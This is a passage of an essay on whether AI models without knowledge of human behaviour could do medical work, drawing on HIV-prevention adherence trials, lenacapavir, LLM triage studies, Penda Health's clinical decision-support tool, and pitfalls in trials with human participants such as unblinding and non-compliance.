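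None of the products significantly reduced infections. Among women assigned to the combination tablet that iPrEx had tested, 61 caught HIV, against 60 in the placebo group. In interviews the women reported using 90% of their doses, and counts of returned products suggested 86%. Laboratory tests found tenofovir in 25% to 30% of blood samples, depending on the product, and at least half of the women in each group had none in their blood at any quarterly test. Yet 91% of the women completed the study.

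With adherence at 29% and an efficacy of 90%, the formula predicts a 26% reduction in HIV infections for the combination tablet. The trial's margin of error barely includes that figure, and its best estimate was a slight increase. One likely reason is that the women who used the products were already at lower risk. They were more often over 25, married and mothers, and women like these were less likely to catch HIV in the placebo groups. Women under 25 caught HIV at a rate of 8.0 per 100 women a year, against 5.7 for the trial as a whole.

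Interviews with some of the women suggested that they had not used the products because nobody knew whether they worked, people associated them with having HIV, and the women had little support from those around them. FEM-PrEP, a similar trial in Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania, also found no protection. According to *ARV-based HIV prevention for women* (2014), FEM-PrEP participants gave further reasons, including a belief that their risk was low, fear of side effects and a dislike of pills. *Facilitators of Adherence to the Study Pill in the FEM-PrEP Clinical Trial* reports that drug levels rose and fell in 60% of the participants whose blood the researchers tested over time. Many of them were taking the pills in some months and not in others.

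In Partners PrEP, a trial with couples in which one partner had HIV, the same combination tablet cut women's infections by 66%, so these two trials do not show that the drug fails to protect women. *Synthesis of protective oral PrEP adherence levels in cisgender women* reports that 19% of blood samples from women assigned to the tablet in Partners PrEP contained no drug, compared with 64% in FEM-PrEP and 71% in VOICE. Marrazzo and colleagues think that the couples did better because both partners knew about the infection and were involved in taking the pills. Adherence therefore depends on the patient's circumstances and is not a fixed property of the tablet.

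### Two injections a year

Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead Sciences, blocks the protein shell of HIV and stays in the body so long that two injections a year are enough. PURPOSE 1 tested it for prevention in 5,338 women and girls aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda. Two in five received lenacapavir, two in five a newer daily tablet, and the rest the tablet tested in iPrEx and VOICE. Every participant got both injections and tablets, one of which was a placebo.

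A group given only placebos would have been unethical because an effective pill already existed. The researchers used HIV tests from the women they screened to estimate that, without PrEP, 2.41 per 100 women a year would be infected. *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* reports that none of the 2,134 women on lenacapavir caught HIV, compared with 39 women on the newer tablet (2.02 per 100 a year) and 16 on the older one (1.69 per 100 a year).

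The newer tablet is smaller than the older one, and its active ingredient is more stable in the blood and enters the target cells faster. Despite these improvements, it did not detectably help women who were mostly not taking it. The women who received lenacapavir injections were also given placebo tablets, and whether they took them made no difference to their protection. In June 2024 an independent committee found that the trial had met its criteria for stopping early, and Gilead began offering the injection to all participants.

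*Significant Publications on Infectious Diseases Pharmacotherapy in 2024* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved lenacapavir in December 2022 for patients with drug-resistant HIV. The agency approved it for prevention in June 2025, and the World Health Organization recommended it for this use a month later. The US list price is $28,218 a year, according to The Gleaner's *New HIV prevention drug offers hope, but limited supply hampers access* (2026). Gilead has licensed six manufacturers to make cheaper versions for 120 countries. The first, from the Indian company Dr. Reddy's, is expected to cost $40 per person a year, according to WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*.

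The Global Fund, an international body that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, announced the first shipment of generic lenacapavir in *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026). The shipment reached Zambia in November 2026, and deliveries were due next in Uganda and then in Zimbabwe early in 2027. By November, more than 189,000 people in ten countries had received a first injection, according to *Cost of new HIV prevention jab that has finally landed in Africa*, and the Global Fund was aiming for three million by the end of 2028. For now, doses are in short supply. The Gleaner describes a clinic in the Ugandan city of Mbarara that received 70 doses in June and ran out within ten days.

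Patients still have to come back for an injection every six months. Orkin, Ghosn and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Persistence on Twice-Yearly Lenacapavir*, found that people in Britain and France were more likely to stay on the injections than on daily pills.

### Choosing by efficacy alone

VOICE, which finished in 2012, showed how much room there was to improve on the daily prevention tablet that the Food and Drug Administration approved that year. Marrazzo and colleagues suggested that vaginal rings or injections might suit some women better than anything they had to use daily. A human-blind chemist who looked only at efficacy would have thought the problem nearly solved. If a pill prevents 99% of infections when taken daily, a better drug can prevent at most one more in every hundred, so the chemist would have had good reason to move on to another disease.

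This knowledge changed which molecule was worth testing for prevention. Gilead started screening women for PURPOSE 1 in August 2021, more than a year before lenacapavir was first approved as a treatment. The trial's rationale was that women were not taking, or not staying on, the existing pills. The older tablet already worked for anyone who took it, so the case for testing lenacapavir for prevention in women depended on behaviour. Behaviour was probably not the only reason for developing the drug, because an infrequent injection is also useful to people who already have HIV.

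An earlier clue was that 71% of women were using injectable contraceptives when they joined VOICE, and only 23% were on the pill. The trial required effective contraception, and clinics influence what women use, so these figures don't purely reflect their preferences. The pregnancy rate was 7.8 per 100 women a year, so a fair number had presumably not kept up with their contraceptives either.

Contraceptives show the same gap between efficacy and effectiveness. Researchers estimate a failure rate for perfect use, meaning every time and according to the instructions, and another for typical use. These are widely used US estimates of how many women become pregnant in their first year with each method:

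| Method | What the user has to do | Perfect use | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | Take one every day | 0.3% | 7% |
| Male condom | Use one every time | 2% | 13% |
| Injection | Return every three months | 0.2% | 4% |
| Copper coil | Nothing for years after fitting | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Implant | Nothing for years after fitting | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The pill fails half as often as the copper coil with perfect use, but almost nine times as often with typical use. Among 1,000 typical users, that would mean about 70 pregnancies a year with the pill and 8 with the coil. A designer who ranked the methods by perfect use would recommend the wrong one to most women who wanted only the lower risk of pregnancy. The contraceptive injection's typical failure rate is twenty times its perfect-use rate because women come back late or not at all, which is a reason to watch how well people keep up with lenacapavir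 injections outside trials.

### What a human-blind chemist could still do

Most of the work on a drug like lenacapavir does not require knowing how patients behave. A human-blind chemist could search for molecules that bind tightly to the virus's shell, predict which would poison the liver, and work out how to make one dissolve slowly under the skin. It could also use the drug's half-life, the time the amount takes to fall by half, to calculate how much remains in the blood at any time after a dose. Researchers can check all of this in test tubes, animals and the blood of volunteers who receive every dose under supervision.

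The AI would be more likely to get the dosing interval wrong. Doctors generally want a drug's blood level to stay steady, because peaks cause side effects and troughs let the disease return. If the drug has a half-life of 24 hours, its level halves between doses with one pill a day, but falls by only 16% with a smaller pill every six hours. A chemist who considered only the blood level would choose four pills a day, including one in the middle of the night. But patients miss more doses when they have to take more each day, so the level in real patients might well be less steady than with a single daily pill.

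Many packs of contraceptive pills contain 21 pills with hormones and seven without, so that the user can keep taking a pill every day and doesn't have to remember when to start again. An AI designing the pack without knowledge of people would treat the seven inert pills as waste. It also wouldn't know that a woman might hide or avoid a bottle of PrEP because someone who saw it could think she had HIV.

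An AI without this knowledge could also reject a good product. In PURPOSE 1, 69% of women on lenacapavir had a reaction where the needle went in, such as a lump or soreness, against 35% of those who had placebo injections. Only four women, or 0.2%, stopped because of these reactions, but a designer adding up side effects would mark the injection down heavily for them.

### Who would have asked for six months

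A defender of human-blind models has a good answer to much of this. Someone could have told the model to design an injection that protects for six months, and the model could have done the rest. That short instruction contains nothing that would help a system manipulate anyone. It doesn't need to specify a half-life of six months, either. Lenacapavir's half-life after injection is roughly ten weeks, so about a sixth of the drug is left after 26 weeks, and the chemist only has to make sure that a sixth is still enough to protect the patient.

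But the person writing the instruction would have had to know that daily products would fail. Before VOICE began in 2009, researchers had asked women like its participants whether they would use such products, and the answers were encouraging. A careful specification based on those answers would have requested a daily tablet or gel, which is what VOICE tested. The interviews and pill counts during the trial would have supported that choice. Only measurements of drug in the blood showed that most of the women were not using the products.

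A developer could now turn that lesson into a general rule for a human-blind model, telling it to prefer treatments that patients have to think about as rarely as possible. Like having a computer generate passwords, this requires no psychology, and it would have favoured an injection like lenacapavir. A later section discusses how far such written rules can go, but this one needs supervision even within contraception. Sterilisation requires nothing of the patient afterwards and fails far less often than the pill in typical use, so a model following the rule would recommend it to women who are on the pill because they want children later.

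## What patients tell and what clinicians do with advice

Much of the evidence for a diagnosis is what the patient says, and patients often leave out symptoms because they don't know which ones matter. Whoever makes the diagnosis then has to explain it to a patient or a colleague, who may misunderstand or ignore it. A language model that knows enough medicine to pass a doctor's licensing exam can still fail to get the necessary information from the patient or to get its answer across.

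### Where the right answer gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how often this happens with large language models (LLMs). Three doctors wrote ten short accounts of someone falling ill in everyday life, revising each until they agreed on the best response, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each account suggested. In one account, a 20-year-old student at the cinema gets a sudden, very severe headache, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain.

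Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of the accounts. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed and which conditions they had in mind. Three randomly assigned groups could each question one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the accounts directly to the models.

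| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the whole account | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. So in roughly 26 of every 100 conversations, the model did not mention a condition it would have named if it had read the account directly. In at least 34 more, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant did not list it.

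The control group's odds of listing a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants who had a model (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Even so, the control group listed one in no more than about 48% of answers. The groups did not differ detectably in their choice of what care to seek. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious the illness was. The models working alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, so even a participant who told the model everything and followed its advice would often have sought the wrong care.

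The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and account. In 16, the participant's first message left out some information the model needed, although the participant had just read the whole account. Only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. One deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

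The models made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the models told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

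Doctors interview patients because patients do not know which details matter, and Bean and colleagues think that AI systems will need similar skills. Asking the student whether his headache came on suddenly takes only medical knowledge, because textbooks list that question. But a system needs a model of people to suspect that he has left something out because he has already decided the cause is stress, or to notice that he has not understood how urgent the advice is.

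### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test a medical model with exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the conditions in their accounts from MedQA, a widely used set based on licensing exams, and the models mostly reached the 60% pass mark. But the models' scores had almost no relation to how well participants did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the corresponding account right.

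A simulated patient is a more realistic test. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it one of the accounts, and had it consult each of the three models, across 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants. Their choices also varied much less. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and account, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

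In the choice of care, a difference of 10 percentage points between two accounts among simulated patients corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3 points among real patients, rather than the 10 that a perfect simulation would have predicted. In naming a condition, the simulated and real results were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten accounts. Better instructions might also produce more lifelike patients. Still, a developer who used simulated patients to supply the knowledge of people that a model lacks would have judged these systems much more useful than they were. The simulated operators in a nuclear control room could mislead a designer in the same way.

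### How much of this applies to newer models

All three models in the study had learned from a great deal of human writing, and they failed anyway. A supporter of human-blind models could argue that knowledge of people gave them little advantage, so a medical model would lose little without it. An opponent could answer that a human-blind model would do even worse, because it would know even less about what patients leave out. The study cannot settle this, because it did not test models without knowledge of people. It does show that medical knowledge alone is not enough when an untrained person both describes the problem and acts on the answer.

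StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that the participants were pretending to be patients. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a short account can convey, and has more reason to pay attention to the reply. But a frightened person may explain things badly. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts left out urgency and stress.

The models were already old when the paper appeared, so it matters whether newer ones do better. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ChatGPT Health, a tool that OpenAI had recently released. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the tool underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, notes that in more than half of the emergencies it recommended seeking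 care within 24 to 48 hours. It did better when the case included vital signs or laboratory results. The tool received the written cases directly, so poor communication by patients cannot explain these errors.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test format accounts for part of the failure. If so, current tools are better than these figures suggest. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, ten times each. The best model was right 78% of the time. Newer models were not better overall, though they slightly outperformed untrained people.

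Real patients also reveal their symptoms gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that models given emergency cases step by step gave too much weight to the problem the patient reported first. One remedy is for the model to ask more questions before it answers. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people with real health questions valued this, even when it delayed the answer by several turns.

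People who are willing to answer questions may not follow the advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviewed research on chatbots that assess symptoms and found that it mostly recorded what people said they would do. Women like those in the VOICE trial also gave encouraging answers before the trial began. None of these works repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison with a control group using a search engine, which would show whether a 2026 model helps.

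### Doctors who overrule a better model

Bean and colleagues cite two experiments in which doctors using a model did worse than the model alone, although clinicians should get more from a model than patients do, because they know what to tell it and can judge its answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and the AI alone did better than both groups. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024), the model improved doctors' diagnoses only marginally, and it did better alone.

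To see how this can happen, suppose a model gets 90% of cases right, a doctor gets 75% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, the model will be right and the doctor wrong about 22 times, and the doctor right and the model wrong about 8 times. A doctor who always accepts the model's answer gets 90 cases right. One who sticks to their own answer in half of the disagreements, whoever is right, gets 82 or 83. To beat the model, the doctor has to be more than three times as likely to overrule it when it is wrong as when it is right. A good doctor who can't tell when the model is wrong will therefore usually make its answers worse by overruling it.

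### The same tool before and after coaching

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, has studied in detail what clinicians do with a model's advice. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then work under supervision for one. In February 2024, Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that commented on a patient's visit when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in a sample of 100 cases, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

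*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. It used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes in the background and showed one of three signals. A green tick meant no concerns, the clinician could open or ignore a yellow bell, and a red pop-up blocked the screen until the clinician acknowledged it.

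Many design decisions had little to do with medicine. Penda first planned to check each visit when the clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda instead ran a check each time the clinician finished a part of the form. Designers added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing kept waiting in case an alert was coming. Penda also chose a fast model over slower ones that reason better, because late advice was no use.

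For eleven weeks, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic had the tool. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had it then rated the notes from 5,666 of the 39,849 visits. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it (confidence interval 3.0% more to 11.1% fewer). In the next seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer (6.8% to 18.3% fewer).

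At the start, 35% to 40% of visits to clinicians with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert. The rate was about the same for clinicians without it, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Penda then began coaching the clinicians, while the language model stayed the same. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had caught a mistake. Each clinician also learned how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their colleagues. The rate later fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for the others.

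Coaching probably does not explain the whole improvement. Engineers made the tool faster at around the same time, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters judged notes, and better notes do not always mean healthier patients. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

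*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool's effect on patients. The trial covered 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, and offered no extra incentives to use the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

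Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted count was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, estimates in the article that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The notes improved with the tool, and the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 1.71 times as high. The trial therefore doesn't show whether better notes and treatment plans helped patients, or whether stronger encouragement would have made a difference.

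### Alerts that nobody acts on

People who see too many warnings start to ignore them, which hospitals call alert fatigue. This can make a less sensitive alert the better choice. Suppose that 10 of every 100 visits contain a serious mistake. A sensitive alert catches 9 of them but also raises 18 false alarms, while a stricter one catches 6 and raises 2 false alarms. If clinicians acted on every alert, they would correct more mistakes with the sensitive one. But if they act on only 40% of its 27 alerts, they will correct fewer than four mistakes, and if they act on 90% of the stricter one's 8 alerts, they will correct more than five.

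A designer without knowledge of people would choose the sensitive alert, because medical knowledge alone would not show that false alarms make clinicians ignore true ones. Penda's designers expected alert fatigue, but they still had to find the right threshold by trial and error. At first, too many red alerts appeared for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda relaxed the rule. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert could trigger the next, so testers got a series of pop-ups.

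Agweyu and colleagues measured how clinicians responded to the finished tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

These figures show how often clinicians disregarded good advice, but fatigue may not be the reason. Some may have disagreed or been in a hurry. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who spoke to Michigan Public, said her team may see five or six patients an hour. If 45% of visits trigger a red alert, as they did at the start of Korom and colleagues' study, a clinician would have to dismiss a pop-up about every 25 minutes. Njeri finds the recommendations helpful about half the time. She says one alert made her check the heart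 of a four-month-old boy she thought had a cold, and a specialist then diagnosed a heart defect.

Clinicians may also learn from the alerts. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and did not fall among the others. This seems to be the opposite of what happened to the Polish endoscopists, whose unaided detection rate dropped after they began using AI, though nobody tested the Kenyan clinicians with the tool switched off. The Kenyan clinicians may also have partly learned to write notes that did not trigger alerts.

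### Which clinical tasks need the least knowledge of people

A clinical task needs little knowledge of people if the evidence is physical and nobody has to be persuaded to act on the result. Examples are finding a fracture on an X-ray, counting the cells in a blood sample, and spotting a harmful mutation in a DNA sequence. A model trained only on biology and medical images could learn these tasks, and a laboratory could often check its answers by a second method. The radiologists' experiment shows that even here a hospital can lose the benefit of the model if a doctor makes the final decision on every image. To avoid this, the hospital could let the model's reading stand in the clearest cases.

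Choosing a dose from a patient's weight and kidney function is nearly as simple, although the best dose may also depend on whether the patient will take it. Deciding over the telephone whether someone needs an ambulance is much harder without knowledge of people, because almost all the evidence is what the caller says, and the caller has to act on the answer. Psychiatric diagnosis is probably harder still, since what the patient says and does is often the main sign of the illness.

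An arrangement like AI Consult falls in between. The clinician interviews the patient, records the findings in a standard form, and explains the treatment, so the model deals mainly with medicine. Ranji notes that language models do well with information in this form. A human-blind medical model could probably do much of the same work if people like Penda's designers and coaches decided when it should interrupt, but it would need a clinician for every patient. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford doctor who was not involved in the trial, told Michigan Public that AI may have its biggest impact by giving people timely and consistent access to care, perhaps through tools that deal directly with patients. Such a tool would have no clinician to notice what the patient had left out.

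## Experiments whose subjects are people

To compare two kinds of steel, an engineer pulls bars of each until they break and records the force. The testing machine may drift during the day, so the engineer tests the bars in random order, but the engineer's hopes for the result don't affect the bars. People in an experiment form opinions about it, and those opinions can change the result. They may feel better because they think they have had the real drug, or act as they think the researcher wants. They may also behave unusually well because someone is watching, skip the treatment, or drop out.

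### What participants expect

Patients who take a placebo, a dummy treatment with no active ingredient, often improve. Some would have improved anyway, since people tend to join trials when their symptoms are at their worst, and some improve because they expect to. Researchers don't have to separate these causes as long as they act equally on both groups. What matters is the difference between the groups:

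measured difference = effect of the drug + (effect of expectation in the drug group − effect of expectation in the placebo group)

In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who treat them know who is getting the drug. Expectation should then be the same in both groups and cancel out when they are compared. Blinding fails when participants can tell from the drug's effects what they have taken, which researchers call functional unblinding.

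Blinding failed almost completely in the trials of MDMA, the drug sold illegally as ecstasy, as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The company Lykos Therapeutics ran two trials in which every participant had psychotherapy, including three sessions after taking either MDMA or a placebo. On a standard 80-point symptom scale, scores fell by 24.5 points with MDMA and 12.6 with placebo in the first trial, and by 23.7 and 14.8 in the second, according to a briefing document the FDA (2024) wrote for its outside advisers. At the FDA's request, Lykos also asked participants at the end of the second trial what they thought they had taken.

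| Participant's belief | Given MDMA (52 answered) | Given placebo (44 answered) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure it was MDMA | 41 | 2 |
| Thought it was MDMA | 8 | 7 |
| Could not tell | 2 | 2 |
| Thought it was placebo | 0 | 14 |
| Sure it was placebo | 1 | 19 |

About 94% of the MDMA group and 20% of the placebo group believed they had taken MDMA, a gap of 74 percentage points. For this gap to explain the whole 8.9-point difference between the groups, the belief alone would have to lower a participant's score by about 12 points (0.74 × 12 ≈ 8.9). That seems a lot, since it is nearly as much as the placebo group in the first trial improved with months of psychotherapy, but an effect of 6 points would explain half the difference.

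This calculation assumes that the belief came first. Some participants may have improved and then concluded that they had the drug, in which case the survey exaggerates the problem. The FDA believed that nobody could quantify the effect of unblinding. It noted that the placebo group improved even though most of them guessed correctly that they had the placebo, so disappointment did not make them worse, though it may have limited their improvement.

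Lykos had independent raters score symptoms without knowing who had received which treatment. This guards against bias from the raters' hopes, but the raters still depended on what participants told them. The FDA and the company had also considered giving the comparison group a low dose of MDMA, but in early studies low doses had made some people anxious. Seven people on 30 mg improved less than eight people in another study who received a placebo from the same therapists. If a low dose makes people worse, comparing the full dose with it would make the full dose look better than it is.

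The FDA's advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the drug to be effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. According to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024), the two who thought it effective also worried about unblinding but could not overlook how large the effects were. Some members suggested that a larger trial would have helped. It would have reduced random error, but if expectation contributed four points to the difference, it would still contribute four points in a trial of 10,000 people.

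The FDA refused approval in August 2024 on three grounds, set out in a letter it later published (FDA, 2025). Unblinding was only part of one of them. About 40% of participants had taken MDMA before, compared with 16% to 21% of Americans with moderate or severe mental illness, and people who know the drug are more likely to recognise it and expect it to help. The FDA also found no good evidence that the benefit lasted. The third ground was that the company had trained staff not to record pleasant effects as adverse events, so there was no proper record of euphoria or of how long the drug impaired people. For a new trial, the FDA wanted few or no participants who had used psychedelics, a measure of each person's expectations at the start, and guesses from participants, therapists and raters about the assignments at the end. It also asked the company to consider a low-dose group again.

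BioSpace's *Lykos Announces Productive Meeting With FDA Regarding Rejected MDMA Drug* reports that the company described a way forward that included another large trial. Lykos has since been renamed Resilient Pharmaceuticals. In August 2026, MAPS (2026), the nonprofit that started and funded the research, responded to a report that Resilient had resubmitted its application without another large trial. Mint's *Elon Musk’s inner circle is pouring cash into making psychedelics mainstream* also reports the resubmission, citing people briefed on the plans. MAPS's founder, Rick Doblin, accepts that there was partial unblinding but says the therapists gave the placebo group high-quality care. His response doesn't address the concern about what participants expected. On 10 September, RAPS (2026), a society for people who work in regulation, reported that the FDA had not yet approved a psychedelic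 drug for any condition.

The FDA issued its final guidance on psychedelic trials in July 2026. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that, for chronic conditions, the FDA advises a double-blind assessment at 12 weeks and longer follow-up to detect relapses. Several companies now use a low dose as the comparison. Compass Pathways tested psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, for depression that other drugs had not relieved. According to BioSpace's *Compass’ Psychedelic Shows Durability ‘In Spades’ as Path to FDA Clears*, two doses of 25 mg lowered scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.8 points more than doses of 1 mg did. Compass Pathways has since completed its application to the FDA.

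This design lets researchers truthfully tell every participant to expect psilocybin, which should make the groups' hopes more equal at the start. But someone who feels nothing for several hours will probably work out which dose they got. A dose strong enough to feel might treat the illness or, as with MDMA, upset people, so designers have to guess how much a person can take without noticing it or being harmed.

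### Guessing the purpose and being watched

Participants also try to work out what the researcher wants. In 1962 the American psychiatrist Martin Orne described asking some acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour. They asked why. When he asked others to do them as part of an experiment, they asked where. He then tried to invent a task so pointless that people would refuse it. He gave them 2,000 sheets of additions and told them to keep working until he returned, but after five and a half hours he gave up before they did. Even when told to tear up each finished sheet, people went on for hours, and many decided that the task must be a test of endurance.

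Orne called the cues that reveal a study's purpose its "demand characteristics". Researchers usually try to hide the purpose, often behind a cover story, and afterwards ask participants what they thought it was. Orne pointed out that asking can fail because participants may not want to spoil the data by admitting they guessed, and researchers may not want to press them and risk having to discard it. He suggested describing the procedure to similar people who don't go through it, and asking how they would behave. If they predict the behaviour the experiment found, participants' guesses about its purpose could explain the result.

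The problem may be smaller than Orne feared in some kinds of research. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants in online survey experiments what the hypothesis was. This made little difference to the answers, even when they offered participants money for confirming the hypothesis. People taking a survey alone at home may care less about pleasing a researcher than his volunteers did.

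Being watched can have a large effect on behaviour. In 2014, a Canadian hospital with electronic counters on its hand-gel dispensers found that staff used the corridor dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. Researchers can watch both groups in a trial equally, so that the effect cancels, or measure behaviour with devices that people soon forget. Watching both groups equally does not always work. Suppose a hygiene campaign raises handwashing from 30% to 50% when nobody is looking, but staff in both groups wash 90% of the time in front of an auditor. A trial that relied on auditors would show no effect from the campaign.

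### Leaving and not following the assignment

Participants who drop out can create an effect where there is none. Suppose 100 people take a useless drug and another 100 take a placebo, and 50 in each group recover on their own. The drug causes nausea, and 20 of the people taking it who have not recovered drop out. Among those still in the trial, 50 of 80 on the drug have recovered (63%), compared with 50 of 100 on the placebo (50%).

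Researchers therefore try to follow everyone, including those who stop treatment. They fill in plausible values for any results still missing, then make those values steadily worse to see how bad they would have to be to change the conclusion. The actual results remain unknown. In the MDMA programme, about a quarter of participants were missing from the long-term follow-up, and those who enrolled in it had generally finished the trials with milder symptoms than those who did not. Some participants had taken MDMA illegally or used ketamine in the meantime. The FDA did its own analysis of this kind and still concluded that the follow-up could not show a lasting benefit.

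Participants who stay but don't take the treatment cause a different error. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of whom are careful. Without the drug, 6% of the careful people and 14% of the others would fall ill. The drug halves the risk, but only the careful people take it. In the placebo group, 30 careful people and 70 others fall ill, a total of 100. In the drug group, 15 careful people and 70 others fall ill, a total of 85.

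Comparing only the people who took the drug with the whole placebo group overstates the drug's benefit. Of those who took it, 3% fell ill, against 10% of the placebo group, a difference of 7 percentage points, but the drug lowered their risk by only 3. The Coronary Drug Project, an American heart trial, showed in 1980 how misleading such comparisons can be. About 15% of the men who took most of their placebo capsules died within five years, against about 28% of those who took fewer. The capsules had no effect, so the men who took most of them must have differed from the others in other ways.

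Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing the groups as the researchers assigned them, whether or not participants followed the assignment. In the example it gives 10% − 8.5% = 1.5 points, which is half the true effect because half the people took the drug. In general, if a share c of the treated group complies and nobody in the other group gets the drug,

intention-to-treat effect = c × effect among those who comply

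A smaller effect takes more people to detect. By the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about 16 × (s/d)² people, where d is the effect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ. If only a fraction c of people comply, the effect shrinks to c × d and the number needed is multiplied by 1/c². If d is a fifth of s, a trial needs 400 people in each group when everyone complies, 1,600 at c = 0.5 and about 4,400 at c = 0.3. With adherence as low as in the VOICE trial, it would need nearly twelve times as many people as with full compliance.

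Researchers can recover the effect among compliers by dividing:

effect among compliers = intention-to-treat effect / (share treated in the drug group − share treated in the other group)

Dividing the 1.5-point difference between the groups by the 0.5 difference in the share who took the drug gives 3 points, the right answer. Subtracting the comparison group's share accounts for people in that group who get the drug elsewhere. Besides random assignment, this method assumes that nobody takes the drug only because the researchers assigned them not to, that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and that assignment affects outcomes only through the treatment itself. A vaccine breaks the second assumption by protecting the neighbours of people who receive it. Unblinding breaks the third, because people who know they are in the drug group may change how they live even if they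 never take the drug. The third also fails if people benefit from taking half their doses but the analyst counts them as untreated. The division increases the uncertainty by the same factor as the estimate, so it does not make up for having too few participants.

A designer who knows about people can try to raise c with a simpler schedule or more help for participants. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the number of participants needed by three-quarters. Some trials instead give everyone a placebo for a few weeks first and exclude those who don't take it. That raises c easily, but the results then apply less well to patients in general.

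### Physicists who hide their own results

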